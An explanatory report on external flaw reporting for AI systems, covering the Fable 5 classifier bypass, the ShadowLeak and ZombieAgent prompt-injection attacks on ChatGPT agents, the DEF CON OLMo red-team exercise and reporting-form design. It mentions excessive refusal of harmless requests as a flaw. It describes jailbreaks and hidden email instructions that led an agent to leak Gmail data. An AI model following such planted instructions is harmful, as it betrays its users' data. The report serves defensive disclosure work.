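# How outside testers' findings reach AI developers: reporting, triage and repair of flaws in AI systems

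## Who tests AI systems from outside, and where their findings go

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, but they cannot foresee every use or attack, and outsiders find many of the flaws. Entrants in hacking competitions, researchers at universities and security firms, government institutes and ordinary users all come across ways in which a system breaks its developer's rules. External flaw reporting is the process in which these people tell the developer what they found and the developer checks, ranks and repairs the flaws. The practice comes from software security, where it is about thirty years old. In AI it is newer and unevenly adopted. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for such reports.

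### One finding, from discovery to repair

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. Alongside the model it ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. That was the *discovery*, and the researchers' written account of it was the *report*.

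Unusually, the US government then learned of the report and, on June 12, placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic carried out the *validity check*, in which a developer reproduces the reported behaviour and checks whether it breaks a rule, and confirmed that the bypass was real. But when Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, all eight produced the same demonstration. That result was relevant to the *severity rating*, the judgement of how much harm a flaw could do. Anthropic rated the bypass as minor because it had unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers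 blocked out of caution. The government had evidently considered it more serious, and the industry had no common scale for comparing the two judgements.

For the *repair*, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, did the *retest*, trying both the old and the new safeguards. *Disclosure*, the public account, came on June 30, the day the export controls ended. The severity judgement and the 99% figure are both Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial interest in getting its models back on sale.

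A developer that accepts reports from anyone needs two more stages, which are hard to see in a case with one famous report. *Removal of duplicates* means checking whether an earlier report or the developer's own testing already covers the same flaw. *Routing* means getting the report to a team able to repair the flaw. OpenAI (2026), for instance, runs separate reward programmes for security and safety problems, and their staff pass submissions to each other. The usual order is discovery, report, validity check, removal of duplicates, severity rating, routing, repair, retest and disclosure. "Triage" covers the sorting in the middle, before anyone investigates in full.

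Cases that don't involve a government can be slower and quieter. In 2025 the security firm Radware found that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak a user's Gmail data, a flaw it named ShadowLeak. According to the firm's timeline, reprinted in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*, Radware reported the flaw on June 18 through Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reward programmes for other companies. The next day, Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI and Radware submitted a more reliable version of the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it only on September 3, eleven weeks after the report. Radware later found ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT, which used the product's newer memory and connector features. OpenAI patched it in December 2025.

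### Reports that run the other way

The Fable 5 case involved two kinds of finding that are easy to confuse. Amazon's report was about Anthropic's product, while the vulnerabilities the model identified were in program code and should be reported to whoever maintains that code.

AI developers also report flaws to others, because their models have become good at finding bugs. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company tells software vendors and open-source maintainers about vulnerabilities it discovers in their work. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the proposal grew out of a two-month response to flaws in the web programming language PHP, one of which the firm Calif had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Under the proposal,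 the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, and the repair is a patch to their code. When the flaw is in an AI system, the AI developer instead receives the report, and its own system needs the repair.

### The basic terms

*Flaw* is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reporting systems and a design for a new one, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm has occurred. For example, a medical-imaging model has a flaw if it reads scans less accurately for one racial group.

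A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could deliberately exploit. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

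A *hazard* is a condition that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues give *vulnerability* the same definition and separate the terms by profession, with safety engineers using *hazard* and security specialists using *vulnerability*. The useful difference is that a hazard doesn't require malice. A chatbot prone to giving bad mental-health advice is a hazard even before anyone acts on the advice.

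An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) traced unusual data transfers to its own cybersecurity tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a hazard has become an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of both. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes ShadowLeak as a flaw that could have led to harm. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), the entry on the later attack, claims that data thefts had already occurred. An AI system wrote both summaries, so the claim about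 thefts needs confirmation from another source.

A *jailbreak* is input from a user that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, as the Amazon researchers' prompting did. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Outside and internal testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic said afterwards that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, though it thought someone probably would eventually.

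In an *indirect prompt injection*, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. ShadowLeak worked this way, and the user did not have to click on anything.

### The testers and their channels

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts testers by how closely they are tied to the developer. First-party testers are the developer's staff, second-party testers work for it under contract, and third-party testers have no contract with it, though some testers fall between these groups. Testers with weaker ties to the developer tend to get less access, although government institutes are an exception.

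Among outside testers, government institutes get the most access. Under a voluntary arrangement, OpenAI gave the UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the reasoning traces of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also switched off selected defences so that the institute could attack the rest one at a time. The institute reported its findings directly to OpenAI's technical teams in roughly weekly meetings. This access makes testing efficient, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find for an attacker without such access.

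Contracted experts usually work before launch and report directly to the developer. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI used 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to test ChatGPT Agent. They submitted 110 attack attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. This group also includes testing firms such as Irregular, which notified OpenAI in July 2026 of an incident during its own exercises with OpenAI's models.

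Bounty hunters mostly have the same access as any customer. They look for flaws in the released product and report them through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, which hosts the programme, often does the first sorting, and lets the hunter follow the case. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Developers are more guarded about dangerous subjects. OpenAI asks applicants to its biological risk bounty for their affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement and join a separate platform. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it put the model back on sale.

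In a competition, the organiser decides what entrants can test and where their findings go. At DEF CON 32, the 2024 edition of a large hacker convention, participants in Generative Red Team 2 received documents stating the target model's purpose and what fell outside it. They filed reports backed by statistical evidence on a dedicated platform, and an independent panel settled disputes. The organiser therefore did part of the triage that a developer would otherwise have done.

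Independent researchers have the weakest position of the expert groups. They typically test through an ordinary account, under terms of service that may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and many companies offer them only an email address. Longpre and colleagues found that some developers have two or three such addresses for different kinds of problem, and that even experienced AI researchers did not know which to use. Reporting takes more work when a flaw is *transferable*, meaning it also appears in other developers' models, because the researcher must find and fill in each company's form. A coordinator can pass a report on to several parties, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software for decades, but AI researchers know less about the center than security researchers do. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not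 report flaws at all, or tell only one developer.

Ordinary users can report flaws through a form for objectionable content, if the product offers one, or post about them on social media. They vastly outnumber the experts and use systems in ways no tester thought of, so they find some flaws that experts miss. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that a report usually either disappears into a developer's email or becomes a public shaming, and that neither reliably gets the flaw fixed.

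### What came from software security

Most of these practices come from software security. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw first to the people who can repair it and later, on an agreed timetable, to the public, so that attackers do not learn of it before it is repaired. Bug bounty programs add payment and written rules for testing. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the non-profit MITRE manages, has given each publicly known software vulnerability a public number so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Later additions to the system record the affected product, the type of weakness and a severity score.

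CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public list, have carried over least well to AI. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted only two for machine-learning systems. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT published a notice about the flaw, but it received no CVE number. OpenAI (2025) can now issue the numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and it generally reserves none for problems on its servers. Because ChatGPT runs on those servers, most repairs to it will not appear in the public list.

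The poor fit comes from two differences between models and ordinary software. The first is that a model's behaviour comes from what it learned in training, so there is often no line of code to correct, as there is with a conventional bug. Cattell and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a better filter around the model, which lets a small fraction of attempts through. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, which assumes that a flaw is kept secret only until a patch is available. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that workshop participants discussed this "unpatchability" at length and reached no consensus on whether the basic framework should change.

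An AI product also contains a lot of ordinary software, so the difference is easy to overstate. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined conventional bugs with a hijacking of the agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AI flaws also differ from conventional bugs because a model's output varies from run to run. A conventional bug usually fails the same way when someone repeats the same steps, so one demonstration is enough to show that it exists. CAISI's full chain of attack succeeded in about half of its attempts. Everyone also expects models to make some mistakes, so a report has to meet a higher standard. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, the maker learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may call only for more training data, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting at once. A developer would treat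 some outputs as unacceptable even if they happened only once.

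## When a bad output counts as a flaw

Because a language model's output varies from run to run, anyone who tries enough times can get one to misbehave. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, written by the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, gives the example of a system that behaves properly 99% of the time, where a tester needs about 100 tries on average to find a failure.

McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a widely used model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw out toxic text will still produce billions of toxic outputs. If every prompt that produced toxic text counted as a vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose billions of them one by one, even if they all had the same cause.

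A *single failure* is one bad output from one prompt, while a *systematic flaw* is a tendency to fail across a class of inputs that the tester can describe, more often than the developer's own account of the system allows. For the few outputs that a developer would never accept, the allowed rate is zero, so one verified example is enough to establish a flaw. For everything else, the tester has to show that there is a pattern and that it contradicts something the developer has stated or implied.

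### Judging against a stated intent

Security professionals define a vulnerability in any software as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. No single definition covers model behaviour, because the same output can be acceptable in one product and unacceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. *Intent* covers the model's purpose, its intended users and how well it should perform. *Scope* sets the boundaries, including known problems the developer does not plan to fix. Developers who publish this information usually do so in a *model card*, a document describing a model's uses, test results and limitations.

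The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes an open model called OLMo, has made very different claims in its model cards. In the card for the DEF CON event, it claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter stopped harmful ones. *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, Ai2's card for a later model, warned that the model had limited safety training, came without an automatic filter on its responses and could produce problematic outputs. A tester who got a toxic answer from the later model would only have confirmed what its card already said.

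Most cards are harder to test than either of these. McGregor, Anoke and Judd complain that developers list benchmark scores without stating what the model is for, so a tester has no stated purpose to judge an output against. They ask whether someone could rely on Ai2's filter to replace the human moderators of an English-language social network in South Africa, which a tester can't determine from a general toxicity score.

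A developer could reduce the number of outputs that count as flaws by promising less. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it passes some threshold, such as a set share of users, whether or not the developer planned for it. The broader definition from Longpre and colleagues also covers implied policies. This protects testers when a developer hasn't stated a policy, but the two sides may then disagree about what was implied.

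### The 2024 OLMo exercise

Generative Red Team 2 tested this way of judging reports on a large scale. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the judging panel, gives the fullest account. Over two days in August 2024, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports on OLMo, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Staff of Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, sat on the panel and acted as the vendor. They had deliberately written a card with claims the model could not meet. If a report showed that the documentation needed to change, its author earned a bounty.

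Participants could write test programs with Inspect, a framework from the UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), but most typed prompts into a web page that the security start-up Dreadnode had built. The software logged every prompt and output, so a participant could not skew the statistics by showing the judges ten failures and leaving out ninety correct refusals.

The judges graded reports in three categories, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out:

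- *Significance* was about whether the report described a violation of the model card that warranted a change to the card or the model.
- *Consistency* was about whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and if so, whether the new results agreed with it.
- *Evidence* was about whether the tester had built a sound dataset and whether its statistics supported the claim.

The best grade for consistency was "unknown", which meant that no published test covered the behaviour. A participant could still argue that an existing test was wrong, but the judges would ask for stronger proof. McGregor and colleagues describe consistency as the check for a conflict with the documentation, but the published rubric puts that check under significance.

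Each report was in effect a small scientific paper, and the panel could not fully review all 200. It started with checks that took little effort and did more demanding ones only if a report passed. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. Most often, the participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once or a few times without showing that it was systematic.

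The panel changed the payments after half a day of judging. It raised the bounty for a report that required a change to the card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 award for a single valid prompt that produced a violation. It then reviewed the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, and each showed again that people could get past the filter, which the panel already knew. At the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it showed a general failure that the card had to mention.

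In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley, a participant, describes earning both kinds of award over a weekend. He says he was fairly new to language models and had to ask the judges what a model card was. They told him to quote the part of the card he thought was wrong and compare the card's failure rate with the one he observed. He collected four $50 awards on the first day. That night he ran 20 different prompts 25 times each and submitted a report at 3 a.m. The judges asked for more data, and after further revisions he received his first $500 award.

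Farley found that small changes to the text of a request made the model much less likely to refuse it. Ai2 added to the card that such changes could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, raising the failure rate from 10% to around 30%. Someone deploying the model can use that figure to judge how far the filter's performance can fall under this type of attack, which a single jailbreak would not show. Farley received two $500 awards, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for his body of work.

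### Legal advice and a permissive filter

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report without needing to get past the filter. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls deciding to target the model card instead of the model. The card did not rule out legal advice, so he asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, and it invented their contents. His first report had eight prompts, with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges told him they needed 20, so he wrote 12 more.

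Ai2 responded by adding a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional. It did not change the model, which presumably continued to invent laws. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. They offer no measurement of this effect, and the warning can only help people who read the card.

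The report also counted as a flaw partly because of which document the judges checked it against. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), published two months earlier, had already told users that the institute's tools could not replace professional advice, but the participants never received those guidelines. A developer that judged reports against all of its documents might have rejected this one because it had already disclaimed the use.

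In this exercise, Ai2's card claimed every common use, and Ai2 then ruled out those that turned out to be unsafe. A developer could instead list only the uses for which it has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. Testers would then have much firmer claims to test, but fewer surprises to report. McGregor and colleagues think the best way to write a card is probably a mixture of the two approaches.

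The other hard case concerned the filter, a separate model called WildGuard that checked for harmful requests and responses. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event's version of the system was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal. A harmful answer could therefore mean that WildGuard had missed the request, or that WildGuard had caught it and OLMo had answered anyway.

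Participants knew WildGuard was guarding OLMo but could not see how the two were connected. A report about "the model" therefore covered OLMo, WildGuard and the connection between them. Ai2 could have prevented some of the failures by inserting a fixed refusal, without retraining either model. McGregor and colleagues therefore want developers to document how the whole system performs, because that is what users interact with.

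The test results behind a model card can also be wrong. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers admit that they had assumed the evaluations behind OLMo's card were accurate, then found that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. A gap between the card and a tester's results may come from a bad benchmark rather than a change in the model's behaviour. The card needs correcting in either case, but the model needs work only if it is itself at fault.

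### How many runs are enough

The judges had a statistical reason to demand more data. If an attack succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the observed success rate is 60%, but with so few runs the true rate could be quite different. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If many testers repeated the experiment and each calculated such a range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

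The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is centred on 57% with a margin of 26 percentage points, so it runs from about 31% to 83%. For 60 successes in 100 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Only the second result supports a claim that the attack works at least half the time, a threshold that OpenAI applies to some of the reports it receives. It does so only narrowly, because with 59 successes the lower end would fall to 49%.

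The number of runs a tester needs also depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer states a failure rate of 10%, 5 failures in 20 runs are enough to cast doubt on it, because the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 47%. Showing that the true rate is only slightly higher than promised takes far more runs.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the tester has counted all of them. Running one prompt 100 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but almost no information about others. Farley's 500 outputs came from only 20 prompts, so they were much weaker evidence about that type of attack in general than outputs from 500 different prompts would have been. Farley himself concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts. Developers can also use statistics to reject a valid report, by claiming that the sample is unrepresentative.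 Often only the developer has the data to check that claim, which is why Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to hear appeals.

### Outputs that people judge differently

Better statistics don't help when people disagree about whether an output is bad. The panel often faced this problem because most participants were trying to get harmful text past the filter.

In some cases the harm depended on why the user wanted the information, and the system could not tell a malicious user, whom it should have refused, from a curious one. The developer can only set a rule for the type of request, state it in the card, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. A tester can then show that the system breaks the rule without proving anyone's intentions.

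A broken rule is not always serious, though. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, published a study of how models respond to terrorist and extremist requests. The study distinguishes compliance from *uplift*. A model complies when it gives the user what they asked for. Uplift is what the model provides beyond what the person could have put together from public sources, so a confident but nonsensical answer provides none. If a model gives useless instructions for a weapon, it has broken the developer's refusal rule, but its errors may keep the danger small. In the legal-advice case, by contrast, the invented laws caused the harm.

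Outputs are also hard to judge when laws and customs differ. McGregor and colleagues mention certain depictions of religious figures, which are illegal or taboo in some places and celebrated in others. If the card names no country or audience, the judges have no standard to apply and fall back on their own. Language was another limit. Shea-Blymyer's first successful attack involved Japanese and Korean, and on the second day the organisers accepted only English because the judges had trouble grading anything else. That made the judging more reliable but excluded failures that would matter to many users. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and having the model refuse it. This would make the reports easier to handle, but people who use the model for that purpose without trouble would no longer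 be able to.

Excessive refusal can also count as a flaw. If a developer claims that its model supports all common uses, and the model regularly turns down harmless requests, the model falls short of the developer's stated intent even though nobody has received anything dangerous. Testers can measure this in the same way as other flaws. *WildGuard*, a paper from the Qatari computing research institute QCRI, describes a test in which the tester sends a model harmless prompts, some worded like jailbreaks, and calculates the share it accepts. A second model classifies each response as a refusal or not, so its mistakes affect the score. The larger obstacle is that developers rarely say how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests than before, but to call that a flaw, a tester would need to show that it exceeded a stated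 limit.

### What a high standard of proof can miss

The strict standard at DEF CON risked excluding early signs of serious problems, because someone who sees a single strange output may not have the time, skills or access to run the prompt a hundred times. AI Village acknowledged when it announced the event that single examples can help testers decide where to look. Farley lost one of his last reports because he had left out the statistics and the event ended before he could count the results. An ordinary user who sees something alarming once is in a worse position, with no judges to approach and no example code.

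The panel used the small award to address this. It let a participant submit an early finding, get paid something for it and learn what a stronger report would need. McGregor and colleagues believe that Farley would not have gone on to win his $500 awards without the $50 ones, but that is their judgement about one person, who had a great deal of help from staff at the event. The award also attracted so many jailbreaks that the panel restricted it within a day. McGregor and colleagues still recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits on how many a developer will pay for.

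A developer can also avoid losing early warnings by requiring less information in the first report. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report with a single sample and let the developer request more data. Longpre and colleagues require only six fields in their reporting form and leave the rest optional. Both approaches shift some of the work of proving a flaw from the tester to the developer. This seems sensible for a one-off output that looks serious, because the developer can rerun the prompt a hundred times far more easily than the person who saw it.

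## What a usable report contains

A developer can rerun a suspicious prompt a hundred times only if the tester supplies the exact wording and identifies the system that answered it. Longpre and colleagues found that reports often lack such details, partly because many reporting forms don't ask for them. An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose a company sells Larder, an imaginary assistant for home cooks, and a user sends the company this message:

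> Your assistant can't do maths. I asked it to halve a recipe and it got it wrong. Please fix this.

The complaint may well be true, but nobody at the company can act on it. An engineer who asks Larder to halve a few recipes will probably see correct answers and close the report. Here is the same flaw in a report that the engineer could use:

| Field | Entry | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
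| Model and version | Larder 3.2, according to the settings page | Test the right model and check whether newer ones share the flaw |
| Access route | iPhone app, version 8.1; website not tried | Look for a cause in the app as well as in the model |
| Settings | Metric units on, memory off, a new conversation for each run | Recreate the conditions of the test |
| Time and place | September 14, 2026, 6 to 7:30 p.m., London; links to the sessions | Find the exchanges in its own logs |
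| Expected behaviour | Larder's help page: "scales every ingredient" | Judge the output against a stated intent |
| Actual behaviour | Larder halved quantities in figures but not in words: 200 g of flour became 100 g, while "two eggs" stayed the same | See the pattern without reading every conversation |
| Runs | 30 recipes with some quantities in words: 21 failures. The same 30 with every quantity in figures: 1 failure | Estimate how common the flaw is and narrow down the cause |
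| Evidence | Full text of all 60 conversations, including the correct ones | Replay the exact inputs and check the tester's count |
| Who could be harmed | Home cooks, who may waste food; no known injuries | Set a priority |
| Public status | Not public; the tester has told no one else and plans a blog post in 30 days | Decide how quickly to reply and repair |

The entry for runs took the tester the longest, and it is probably the most useful. With 21 failures in 30 recipes, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 52% to 83%, so the flaw is common even if its exact rate is unclear. The second batch is a *control*, a repeat of the test with one thing changed. Only one of those recipes failed, which suggests that Larder's arithmetic is sound and that it has trouble with quantities written as words.

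The tester doesn't have to explain what caused the flaw. Academics who advised Longpre and colleagues doubted that outsiders could tell whether the cause was training data, user feedback or hidden instructions, especially in a closed system. They suggested making the question about cause optional and asking only for the tester's best assessment.

The version and access route matter because developers offer the same model in many forms. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode. People reach it through a website, an API (the interface that lets other software use the model) or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. An engineer who reads only that "Claude" failed doesn't know which of these to test. API users can often also set the *temperature*, which controls how much the outputs vary, and write the *system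 prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Either can determine whether a flaw appears.

The time of a test may be the only clue to which model was running, because many online products don't show users the version and a flaw may disappear once the developer changes something. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they would like reports to include a link to the session, filled in automatically. They also wanted to know the tester's country, because their legal duties vary by country, for example under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

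The entry on harm is hard to fill in because some flaws do little damage to any one person but a great deal across millions of users. Academics gave the examples of subtle misinformation and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask for two severity ratings, one for the individual and one for society.

Public status affects how fast the developer has to move. If a flaw is already public, attackers can read about it too.

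### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI operate four of them. The others come from security organisations, public databases of AI failures, the OECD, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. The researchers chose the systems that people in the field discussed most, so the results may not hold for smaller developers. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics.

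The researchers counted the fields in each form and checked which of 29 kinds of information it covered. The table gives their figures for seven of the systems. A range means the number of fields depends on earlier answers.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security reports through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
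| Google, bounty programme for AI products | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| OECD, proposed common framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |

A longer reporting form doesn't always gather much more information. CERT's form has at least 23 fields and OpenAI's has seven, but CERT's covers only two more kinds of information.

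Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems from the comparison and the consultations. The first is that people struggle to find the right channel and to learn what will happen to their report. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* goes further, claiming that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to its developer. Researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, publish their findings or control who else saw them. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations.

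Unclear scope is the second problem. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Several forms accept only vulnerabilities, so they would exclude the Larder report, because nobody could exploit a failure to halve two eggs. Reporting systems also classify flaws and harms differently, which makes it hard to transfer a report from one to another.

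The third problem is that forms vary and often omit information engineers need. Most collect only the model's name, or leave the tester to add the version and access route in a general text box. A tester who doesn't know that these details matter will probably leave them out.

The fourth is that reports rarely reach anyone beyond the first recipient. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a tester reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Only Google and CERT ask whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, although recipients and coordinators called this information critical for setting priorities.

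The fifth problem is a lack of guidance on evidence that may be illegal to possess, above all child sexual abuse material.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to solve these problems with one form for any general-purpose AI system. It follows a 2025 proposal for coordinated reporting that Longpre and Appel helped to write. The tester begins with three yes/no questions:

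- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

Answering yes to the third question stops the normal process. The answers to the other two determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Unless a spoiled cake counts as harm, the Larder tester would answer no to all three questions and file a hazard report.

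These answers also determine which questions come next. Someone reporting a vulnerability has to consider what an attacker could do and what access the attack would need, while the Larder tester never sees those questions. Later, picking a product brings up links to the policies the flaw may violate, and picking a broad type of harm opens a list of narrower ones.

The paper lists six required fields, though an appendix gives six to eight. The core fields are an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The tester can leave out contact details. Optional questions bring the total to as many as 30 fields and cover most of what the Larder report contained, including session identifiers, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files and public status.

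This compromise addresses two concerns. Security researchers warned that a long form with many required fields would discourage reporting, while developers wanted more detail because each missing item takes up their time or requires another message to the tester. Conditional questions appear only when they apply, so a form can cover attacks thoroughly without burdening someone who has found a biased answer. People who have only part of the information can mark some fields as "unknown", read definitions of technical terms, and add free text when none of the listed options fits.

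The FLARE-AI form still can't make a tester run more tests, and a report with only the required fields could describe one bad output without steps for reproducing it or a count of runs. Reproduction steps are optional, and Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to ask follow-up questions. Bugcrowd's outline of a standard AI flaw report includes reproduction steps, along with system information, timestamps and a description.

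Anonymity makes it harder for a developer to ask a tester for more information, such as further prompts. At DEF CON, both Farley and Shea-Blymyer won awards only after the judges had asked them for more data. The form therefore encourages people to leave contact details and explains how the recipient will use them, but the details are optional because some reporters may fear retaliation.

When the tester finishes, the software produces a file in which every piece of information carries a standard label. Another organisation's software can read these labels, sort the report and convert it to its own format without anyone retyping it. Testers can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The software suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. By default, the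 software keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to target.

Standard labels help only if the entries are correct. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about a method for extracting part of a model's internal parameters through its API. The field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the tester extracted the final layer of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Software that sorted reports by that field would not file this one under either model. The sample is only an illustration, but a hurried tester could easily make the same mistake, and a person reading the description would be more likely to catch it than a program.

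### When the evidence may be illegal

Child sexual abuse material needs a separate reporting route because possessing or submitting it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues call these *strict-liability* cases, because a good reason for having the material may be no defence. Image and video generators are especially prone to producing it.

Testers are usually advised to repeat the prompt many times and save every output, but this becomes dangerous when a flaw produces illegal material. Each run could create more of it. Attaching the results to a report would pass them on to staff at the developer or bounty platform, and a system that sends one report to several recipients could spread them further. In the comparison of 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such reports, though Google's bounty programme does direct researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

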